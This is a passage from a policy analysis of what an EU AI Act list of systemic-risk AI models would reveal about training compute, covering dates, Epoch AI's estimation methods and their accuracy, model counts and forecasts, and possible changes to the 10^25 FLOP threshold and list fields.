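#### The release date

Researchers usually have to rely on the release date, which can be a little vague. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". The legal date of market placement depends on whether any of those first organisations were in Europe. For Astra the difference is a few days, which hardly matters, but another company could run a private preview for months.

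The Commission's rule on versions creates a bigger problem, because a product from 2027 could share a legal market date with one from 2025.

Even without a regulator's help, outsiders can sometimes narrow down when a model's training ended. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives GPT-6 Astra a knowledge cutoff of April 2026, which is the latest date its training data covers. Training must therefore have ended between April and the model's release in September, a window of about five months.

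#### The listing date

Of the five dates, the list would directly supply only the listing date, which is probably the least useful because it would depend on how often the Commission updates the page. A model that just misses a quarterly update would be listed three months later, and frontier compute grows about 1.5-fold in that time. With yearly updates, the delay could reach a year, in which compute grows fivefold.

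Listing dates would be least informative about timing in the first edition. If the Commission published 30 names on one day, as it did with the first 19 online platforms under the Digital Services Act, every model released since August 2025 would have the same listing date. A graph of entries over time would jump from zero to 30 and would not show how AI grew before that day.

A second jump could follow in August 2027, when the extra time for older models runs out, and the new entries would include some of the smallest models on the list. The jump would come from the Commission adding older models late, though on a graph it could look like a surge of large new ones.

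Researchers who saved each edition of the list could at least tell which two updates a model was added between, but not the exact date, so the timing would be censored as well as the compute. For models already on sale, they would do better to use the launch date than the listing date.

### What a researcher could still learn

The list would be most useful for models close to the threshold. Epoch AI's mid-2025 review found 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 FLOP but couldn't confidently rule out. For some, the estimate's margin of error overlapped the threshold, and for others, developers had disclosed too little for any estimate. Epoch AI also counted eight models as above the threshold without being able to estimate their compute numerically, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It inferred their scale from their performance and how much hardware their developers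 had.

A list entry can change an outside estimate of training compute a lot. Suppose the best estimate for a model is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and its error follows a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The chance that the model passed the 10^25 threshold is then about 37%. If the model is listed because its provider notified the Commission, a researcher can rule out values below 10^25, apart from the provider's own margin of error. The middle estimate rises to about 1.5 × 10^25, nearly double. An entry for Grok-3 would barely change its estimate, which is already 46 times the threshold.

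A model's absence from the list is much weaker evidence about its size than its presence, since a model can be missing for reasons unrelated to its size. A researcher should therefore raise the compute estimate for a listed model and leave the estimate for an unlisted one roughly unchanged.

Newcomers' models tend to fall in this uncertain range. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 figures, the first models above the threshold from five relatively new entrants are all estimated at 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The five are Inflection in the United States, Zhipu AI and Huawei in China, Mistral in France, and the oil company Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Mistral and Aramco low-precision. If such an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, a value of 1.1 × 10^25 makes it only slightly more likely than not that the model passed the threshold.

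An official entry would largely settle whether a new company or country had trained a model at this scale. It would also imply a minimum amount of hardware. Training with 10^25 FLOP takes about 950 H100 chips running for a year at a third of their peak speed, or about 3,800 running for three months. If the company were in a country subject to export controls on chips, or one only starting to build its own AI industry, confirmation that it had access to that much hardware would be significant new information.

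The date of an entry also gives the latest date by which the company had trained the model or committed to training it. Assuming a frontier of 10^27 FLOP and fivefold annual growth, a company whose first model appeared in a January 2027 update would be at most about three years behind the leaders in compute, and might have caught up with them. But Aramco, for example, could train a much larger model for use in Saudi Arabia and never appear on the list.

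The number of models on the list, minus any designated below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would be a minimum count of the models above it. This minimum could show that a forecast was too low, but hardly ever that it was too high. For example, Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the number of models above the threshold by the end of 2026 is 51 to 119. If the Commission listed 130, the forecast would have been too low, because the likely omissions would only raise the true number. If it listed 30, the forecast could still be right, because unlisted models could make up the difference.

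A minimum for total compute can be calculated in the same way, but it is too low to be very useful. If a list had 40 entries, each for a separate training run above the threshold, those runs would have used at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. That is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra alone.

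## Checking the list against outside estimates and company disclosures

Researchers would have to check a published list for gaps against the sources they already rely on, mostly Epoch AI's estimates and the little that companies disclose.

### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,500 AI models. An automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add other models by hand. A major model should appear within two weeks of its release.

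According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the simplest case is a developer that publishes its training compute. If the developer gives only the model's size (P) and the amount of training data (D), Epoch AI estimates compute as 6 × P × D. It prefers this formula to the hardware method, which usually requires guessing utilisation, typically 30% to 50% of peak speed for large training runs.

ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that generates pictures, is a simple case for the hardware method. OpenAI disclosed that training took about 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation:

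2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

For some larger models, the best evidence of training compute is the training cost. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Mistral Large from its training cost and the rental price of chips. The result is sensitive to the rental price. A hypothetical company that spent $30 million on H100 chips at $3 an hour would get 10 million chip-hours, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at a third of peak speed. At $4 an hour, the same budget would buy 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Anthropic's comments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest only that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". From this, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a best estimate of 3.4 × 10^25.

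A developer's total hardware also limits how large a training run can be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity used by five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI.

When even these clues are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the model's score and takes the median across benchmarks.

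To test this method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of some models and estimated it from their scores. The last three rows of the table come from one test that hid the Llama 3 family together.

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Correct side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
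| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Smallest Llama 3 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Middle Llama 3 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Largest Llama 3 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and five of the seven were too high. Two put a model above the threshold when it was really below it, and none made the opposite mistake. Seven tests is a small sample, but overestimates are to be expected because developers keep learning to get better scores from the same compute, so the curves overestimate the compute used to train newer models. Epoch AI reduces the problem by comparing models only with others of similar or better efficiency.

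The method also fails for reasoning models such as o1, because they use a lot of extra compute while answering. Most leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, so test scores are probably a poor basis for estimating their training compute.

Epoch AI has even less evidence for video models, which have no standard benchmarks. It judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 had passed the threshold because people preferred their output to that of Movie Gen, which Meta had trained with slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI and Google had more hardware.

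### How certain the estimates are

Epoch AI grades its confidence in each record in the database, and each grade has a 90% interval. A "confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" value within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" value within a factor of 31. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" record because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Taken literally, a factor of 31 either side of the GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives a range from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The uncertainty about GPT-4's compute is probably smaller, because one grade covers compute, model size and dataset size together and reflects whichever is least certain.

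In its mid-2025 review of models above the threshold, Epoch AI used slightly different labels. Grouped by developer, its 33 models look like this:

| Developer | Models | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Nine others | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models, and Epoch AI has no high-precision estimate for any of them. Its high-precision estimates are for models from companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Huawei, which published enough detail for the 6 × P × D formula. Official compute figures from the Commission would therefore add the most information about models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A list of names alone would add much less, because most of these models are well above 10^25 FLOP on any reasonable guess.

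### How many models have passed each threshold

Published counts of models above 10^25 FLOP range from 12 to more than 30, and they don't rise steadily over time.

| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | About 20 | 0 | *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, from Epoch AI's page |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | Epoch AI |
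| April 2026 | 12 | Not given | Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site |
| May 2026 | More than 30 | Not given | Tech Jacks Solutions |

The first three counts agree well. Of the 33 models in the mid-2025 review, 21 had come out by the end of 2024, which matches the "around 20" in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Developers released or announced the other 12 in the first five months of 2025.

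Both rows show two models above 10^26 FLOP, but they may not be the same two. The mid-2025 pair is Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May, after the April count. The second model in April was perhaps GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI later estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below that threshold.

The figure of 12 comes from Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, which attributes it to an April 2026 report by Epoch AI and describes the 12 models as "notable". That label hardly explains the low number, because Epoch AI counts any model that cost over a million dollars to develop as notable, which should include practically every model above 10^25 FLOP. The figure may instead cover only the smaller set of "frontier" models above the threshold, which Epoch AI's *Overview* defines as models that were among the ten largest by training compute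 when they came out. Or the site may have confused models with developers, since the 33 models of mid-2025 came from exactly 12 developers.

Less than two weeks later, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually* (2026) put the number at more than 30 and could not explain the jump. It had no working link to its source, and the growth rate in its title is implausible. If frontier compute had grown 44-fold a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would have reached about 2 × 10^30 FLOP by March 2026, thousands of times more than the largest known training run. Neither of the site's counts is good enough to use as data.

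Epoch AI's latest itemised count still appears to be the one from mid-2025. None of the ten most recent entries in its *Data Insights*, up to 3 December 2026, updates it. Including Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has named at least four models above 10^26 FLOP, but the real number is almost certainly higher.

Anyone can download the database and count the rows above a threshold, but in mid-2025 this would have given 25 models instead of 33, because eight had no numerical estimate. The count would also differ from that of an official list, which would combine all of a provider's versions from one pre-training run. For example, Epoch AI counts o1 and o3 separately but suspects that OpenAI built both on an earlier model.

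Coverage may also get worse. Of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, only 156 met the notability criteria, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI expects its projections to cover only a fraction of the models trained with a thousandth or less of the largest model's compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the 10^25 FLOP threshold will be a thousandth of the largest model's training compute by early 2028. Smaller developers will probably train many of the models just above the threshold, and few outsiders will look at those closely.

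### How the forecasts have fared

Kumar and Manning were unsure of the inputs to their April 2025 forecast of model counts, so they gave a range as well as a median.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP (median) | Above 10^26 FLOP (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

For the end of 2028, the 90% interval is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The upper limit is about three times the lower one in both cases.

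Kumar and Manning caution that their figures aren't counts of regulated models, because they count models by compute alone and leave out the Act's rules on market placement, contested classifications and versions.

Epoch AI made a projection a month later with a different method, which starts from the largest training run and assumes that other models will be distributed below it much as they have been since 2010. Its median was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, compared with 7 and 24 in Kumar and Manning's forecast. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Epoch AI's alternative scenarios for the start of 2027 range from about 10 models to about 80.

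Kumar and Manning's forecast was on track in mid-2025. They predicted a median of 45 models at the end of 2025, up from 21 a year earlier, and 12 of the 24 new models this required had appeared in the first five months. But this is a weak test, because part of that period had already passed when they published.

Uncertainty about which models counted was also nearly as large as a year's growth. If all 33 of Epoch AI's models were above the threshold, the true number in mid-2025 could have been anywhere from 33 to 55, because Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22. The forecast for the end of the year falls in the middle of that range.

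Without a newer count of models, only the inputs to Kumar and Manning's forecast can be checked against 2026 data. They assumed that total compute for AI would grow 4.1-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over two years, compute would grow seventeenfold at the first rate and sixfold at the second, so the forecast may be too high. But Epoch AI also finds that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a few leading companies are taking a growing share of the world's chips, the largest training runs could stay on trend while the number of models above 10^25 FLOP falls short of the forecast.

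### What companies have disclosed about their models

Providers don't have to announce their notifications, and the statements that Epoch AI has collected are about compute, not legal status. For example, Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it released the model in July 2024 and so has until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

A published compute figure may be too imprecise to show which side of the threshold a model is on. Inflection, an American start-up, announced in 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP, so the model could be slightly over or slightly under the threshold.

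Inflection later reported that it had trained the next version, Inflection-2.5, with 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. But Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25, reasoning that the newer model did better on many benchmarks and had probably used at least as much compute as its predecessor. That guess is sensible, but developers sometimes train better models with less compute.

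Other companies' statements are useful mainly when combined with other evidence. Epoch AI based its high-precision figures for Grok-2 and Grok-3 on training time, available hardware, and comments from xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it used a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training cost "a few $10M's", which was consistent with an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP based on test scores.

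### What EU rules already make public

#### Training-content summaries

The training-content summary that every provider must publish also gives the date the provider placed the model on the EU market. This date is the most useful part for researchers because it shows when the model became subject to the Act, which a press release may not show.

The summary can't replace a compute figure, because the 6 × P × D formula needs both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The summary doesn't have to include the number of parameters, and it gives the amount of data only in what Open Future calls broad, approximate ranges.

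Providers were also slow to publish summaries of their training data. In December 2025, four months after the duty to do so began, Open Future found only brief descriptions for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models, far less than the template requires. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to publishing the summary.

AIAL had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began. They did worse on usefulness than on transparency, with average grades between C- and D. No provider had named the specific websites it collected data from, though the template asks for them.

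AIAL judged 20 summaries missing, not counting those for models with the 2027 deadline. By its figures, about two thirds of the models that needed a summary had one. That is a large improvement on December, probably because the Commission could now impose fines.

The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, and AIAL found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's more or less by accident. A researcher who can't find a summary can't be sure that none exists.

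Many providers named one model in a summary and didn't mention others derived from it, so it was often unclear which models the summary covered. AIAL plans to treat models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol as separate models that each need a summary, even if one is the base of the other. The Commission would count them as one model if they came from the same pre-training run. Under AIAL's rule, the number of missing summaries could rise without any company disclosing less.

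AIAL also considers Luna and Sol to have systemic risk, because they are large, technically advanced and among the leading models. AIAL is very likely right, but an official list would give the Commission's own judgement instead.

#### Summaries of safety documents

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and of their reports on each model with systemic risk. The report summaries should describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. Companies promise to publish these summaries only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

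The Code doesn't require these summaries to include training compute. But a provider needs a model report under the Code only for models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes such a summary for a named model has in effect acknowledged that the model belongs in the strict tier. A researcher could use these summaries to build a partial list of such models. Only documents that refer to the Code or to the Act's strict tier should count, because AI companies published safety reports long before the AI Act applied and still do so for other reasons.

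### How a list would test the estimates

Epoch AI's confidence grades roughly indicate where a list would be most informative. The table below shows the chance that a model passed 10^25 FLOP for different compute estimates and grades, if the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale and researchers know nothing else about the model.

| Estimate | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
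| 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 91% | 74% | 67% |
| 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Over 99% | Over 99% | 97% |

The confidence grade matters most in the two middle rows, where a model's appearance on the list would add little to a confident compute estimate but could remove real doubt about a speculative one. The percentages in those rows are probably too low, because researchers usually know something about a developer's hardware and the grades reflect more than uncertainty about compute.

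For the largest models, outside estimates would be more useful for checking the list than the reverse. If GPT-6 Astra were missing, a late notification or an older entry covering the same pre-training run would be a more likely explanation than OpenAI having trained it with less than 10^25 FLOP.

An outside estimate near the threshold can be correct even if it doesn't match the list. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from its main training figure, while the Commission includes it in the total. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 3.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI could correctly record 7 × 10^24, but the company would still have to notify the Commission because the total, 1.05 × 10^25, is over the threshold.

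Researchers could also use the list to check whether the estimates are too high in general, as the tests of the benchmark method suggest. Among 20 models that Epoch AI puts at almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, with errors that are typically a factor of two, about 10 should be on the list if the estimates are right on average, but only five or six if they are typically 1.5 times too high. Chance alone could produce a difference that large about one time in twenty, so 20 models would be barely enough to detect the problem. Late and missing notifications would also shorten the list, making the estimates look too high even if they weren't.

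This test couldn't start with Epoch AI's best public record, its mid-2025 review. All 33 models in the review, and the 22 that it couldn't rule out, were released before August 2025, except one that Meta was still training, so a list published tomorrow might not include any of them. For a fair comparison, Epoch AI would need to publish a similar review of models released since August 2025, preferably before the Commission's list comes out, so that nobody could suspect Epoch AI of adjusting its estimates to match.

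## How a new threshold or a fuller list would change the data

The European Commission could move the 10^25 FLOP threshold or publish more about each model than its name. Moving the threshold would change which models are on the list, so counts from before and after the change would not be comparable. Publishing more about each model would make the entries more informative without affecting the count.

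### The power to move the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which changes limited parts of a law without a new vote on the whole. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, so a threshold adopted today couldn't apply before March 2027. Most other changes to the AI Act must go through the full legislative procedure, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

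The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP and the leaders can afford much more. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues add two more reasons to raise it: society gets better at handling models that once seemed risky, and a regulator can examine only so many models. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower one could capture many old models.

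They prefer a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but don't expect any figure to last. If training compute grows four- or fivefold a year, they reason, the threshold should rise at about the same pace. By that logic, the 10^26 they recommended in October 2025 would already be 4 or 5 × 10^26. They propose a review every six months, although elsewhere in the study they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

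In July 2025 France and Germany were also pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and the Commission was preparing to brief governments on its plans, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, Bertuzzi reported. The legal text that the European Commission displays, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. In November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders, on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk, who doesn't mention a new threshold. No public Commission proposal for a specific figure is known as of early December 2026.

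### What a higher threshold would do to a time series

The earlier example of the limits of counting used a hypothetical industry that releases 20 models a year and roughly quadruples the compute of its typical model annually. The table adds a count at 10^26 FLOP and shows what a researcher would see if the Commission raised the threshold at the start of year 3.

| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New entries if the threshold rises in year 3 |
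|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |

New entries fall by 23% in year 3, although compute keeps growing at the same rate. The total on the list could fall even more, because older models with compute between the old and new thresholds would probably no longer be presumed to have systemic risk. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, raising the threshold at the end of 2026 would remove 53 of 77 models, if all 77 had been on the list.

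In return, each remaining entry would be more informative. The largest known run used about 10^27 FLOP, so with a threshold of 10^26, a listed model's training compute could be anywhere in a tenfold range instead of a hundredfold one. The count would also stay useful until nearly every new model passed the higher threshold. In the example, typical compute takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, so the move to 10^26 would only delay that problem by about 20 months.

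The AI Office would also stop receiving unpublished compute figures for most models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because providers must notify the Commission only of models in the strict tier. Newcomers' models tend to be in that range, where an official entry adds most to outside estimates.

Erben and colleagues also describe a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. The number of listed models would then reveal little about growth in training compute, because the rule is meant to keep that number manageable. But the threshold itself would become a data series. If the Commission raised it from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, anyone could infer that it believed the largest run had reached 4 × 10^27. However, a leading developer could disclose a large run, or time the disclosure, to raise the threshold and remove its smaller models from the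 strict tier.

### Why two levels beat one

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a delegated act could change the threshold's value, add more thresholds, or both.

A second level would let a researcher who knows how many models developers released separate the size of the typical model from the spread of sizes around it, which a single count can't do. In year 2 of the example, 77% of new models are above 10^25 FLOP and 31% are above 10^26. On a bell curve, those shares put the two levels 0.75 standard deviations below the mean and 0.5 above it, so they are 1.25 standard deviations apart. They are also one order of magnitude apart, which gives:

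s = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

m = 25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 25.6

Here s is the standard deviation and m the mean of the logarithms, as before. The typical model therefore used 10^25.6, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the value assumed in the example. Rounding the counts to whole models, 15 and 6 out of 20, would still give 3.7 × 10^25. Repeating the calculation each year would give the growth rate. The researcher would still need a reliable count of releases, and the sizes would have to roughly follow a bell curve.

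Publishing counts at two levels would also keep the data comparable if the legal threshold changed. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 but still published the number of models above 10^25, the old series would continue.

### Fields that would make an entry easier to interpret

A field giving the legal ground for listing would show whether a model is on the list because its provider notified the Commission, because the Commission found that the provider had not done so, or because the Commission designated the model on the criteria in Annex XIII. Only in the last case might the model's compute be far below 10^25 FLOP. The field would become more important if the Commission used another power in Article 51(3), which lets it supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities. Models could then enter the systemic-risk category on test scores, and being on the list would no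 longer imply any particular amount of compute.

With a lineage identifier, an arbitrary code shared by all versions from one large pre-training run, researchers could match product names to runs. They could have grouped the 11 releases of the hypothetical provider described earlier into three market-facing runs. A second code identifying the parent model would keep them from counting the original model's compute twice when another company modifies it.

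The date of notification, together with the release date, would give a rough length for the whole project of training a large model. It would also show whether providers notify on time. The entry would need a note if the model crossed the threshold only through later training. The month would be precise enough, since compute growing fivefold a year rises by only about 14% in a month.

Erben and colleagues recommend a tiered notification that would provide a better date. The provider would file when it commits the compute, again with more detail when training ends, and a third time when the model is final. The second filing would date the end of training, the date researchers most want, and would let the provider replace its planned compute figure with the actual one.

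Providers' training-content summaries already include the date each model was placed on the EU market, so repeating it on the list would take providers no extra work. Researchers could then plot the models in even a first edition of the list by the month each reached the EU market, instead of plotting them all at one listing date.

A model can leave the systemic-risk category because the Commission accepts its provider's arguments, because the Commission reassesses a designation, or because the threshold rises. If a list of 40 models gains 10 in a year and loses 15, a researcher who looks only at the totals may conclude that frontier training is shrinking. If the list recorded the date and reason for each removal, the researcher could rebuild it for any past year. This record would matter most just after the threshold rises, when many of the smaller models could disappear at once.

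### What a compute band would add

Publishing each model's compute to two significant figures would be ideal for researchers, but providers would probably not accept it. The obvious compromise is to publish a compute band for each model. Bands half an order of magnitude wide would start at 10^25, 3.2 × 10^25, 10^26 and 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the Commission would add higher bands as training compute grew.

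A 3.2-fold range equals about nine months of growth at the current rate, by the same conversion as for the hundredfold range earlier.

| Width of the range | Growth it represents at 5× a year | At 4× a year | Largest error if a researcher guesses the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (names only) | 34 months | 40 months | 10-fold |
| 10-fold | 17 months | 20 months | 3.2-fold |
| 3.2-fold | 9 months | 10 months | 1.8-fold |
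| 1.8-fold | 4 months | 5 months | 1.3-fold |

The error would be at most 1.8-fold, whereas even an Epoch AI estimate graded "confident" can be off by a factor of three. The errors would largely cancel out in an average over a year's models. If 20 models are spread evenly within their bands, the typical error in their average size is about 8%.

Bands would even help with the question of whether growth has slowed. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3 and GPT-6 Astra, released 19 months apart, are both in the band from 3.2 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. If the Commission confirmed that, compute could have grown at most 3.2-fold between them, or about 2.1-fold a year, far below the long-run trend. (Grok-3 has until August 2027 to comply, so the comparison would have to wait.)

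The example also shows the weakness of bands, which is that a small difference in compute can change the result. If OpenAI's own figure for Astra were slightly above 10^27 FLOP, the model would move up a band and the possible growth would rise to tenfold, or 4.3-fold a year, which is consistent with the trend. Errors as large as the Commission's 30% margin would put roughly one model in eight in a neighbouring band. That would have little effect on an average over many models, but it could change the outcome of a comparison between two.

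### Objections and how the Commission could meet them

Competitive concerns about listing a model are strongest before its release, when an entry could alert rivals to a large training run. The Commission could avoid this by listing models only after they reach the market. Researchers would lose almost nothing, because they plot models by release date.

Even after a model's release, rivals would learn something new from its compute band, especially if it came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose training compute outsiders can estimate only roughly. The Commission could publish the model's name at release and its compute band a year later. By then, the training compute of frontier models would have grown about fivefold, so rivals would learn little about the developer's current plans. The delay would be acceptable to researchers studying growth over several years.

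Security officials might object that the list would identify the models most worth stealing. The objection is weak for well-known products, and knowing a model's compute band doesn't help anyone break into a data centre. It is stronger for unreleased models and for details of a company's chips or their location, but the list doesn't have to include any of these.

A provider whose model is near the edge of a band could also choose whichever of the two estimation methods puts the model in the band it prefers. It would have little reason to do so while no duty depended on the band, though it might want to look bigger than it is. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which could expose a company that understated it. Wide bands limit the effect of choosing a method, because the average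 gap between the two, a factor of 1.4, can move a model by at most one band.

The administrative objection concerns the AI Office's workload. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36. For dates up to August 2026, the uncertainty in the projections by Erben and colleagues ran from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. A workload near the upper end would be a good reason to raise the threshold, but a weaker reason to withhold a compute band, since the provider has already sent the figure and an official only has to sort it into a range. The lineage identifier would take more work, because the Office would have to judge which products share a training run. It could start with the provider's own grouping and correct it where necessary.

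### What the Commission could do without a new law

In the European Commission's displayed text, Article 52(6) protects confidential information but doesn't otherwise limit what the list may contain, so the Commission could add most of these fields at any time.

| Change | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Legal ground, market date, record of removals | A decision by the Commission under Article 52(6) |
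| Lineage identifier, notification date, compute band | The same, but providers could claim confidentiality |
| Threshold of 10^26, or a second threshold | A delegated act under Article 51(3) |
| Compulsory publication of compute figures | An amendment to the Act |
| Compulsory notification at 10^25 after the threshold rises | An amendment to the Act |

The simplest way for the Commission to publish the fields in the second row is to get the provider's consent. Companies that already publish enough for outsiders to calculate their training compute, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, would have little reason to refuse. If a provider did refuse, the Commission could leave the field blank and mark it as withheld, so that readers could at least tell a secret figure from a missing one.

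Tiered notification falls between the last two kinds of change. The Commission could revise its Guidelines to ask providers for a corrected figure at the end of training, but it couldn't make them send one, because Article 52(1) requires only one notification. If a provider didn't send the figure, the Commission would have to request the provider's technical documentation.

If the threshold rises, that documentation could be used to continue the 10^25 series. Most providers outside the strict tier must keep it too, so the AI Office could still ask for compute figures for models that no longer belonged in that tier. The Article 52(6) list couldn't include those models because it covers only models with systemic risk, but the Commission could publish a yearly total without naming them. It could do the same for models whose providers had successfully contested their classification.
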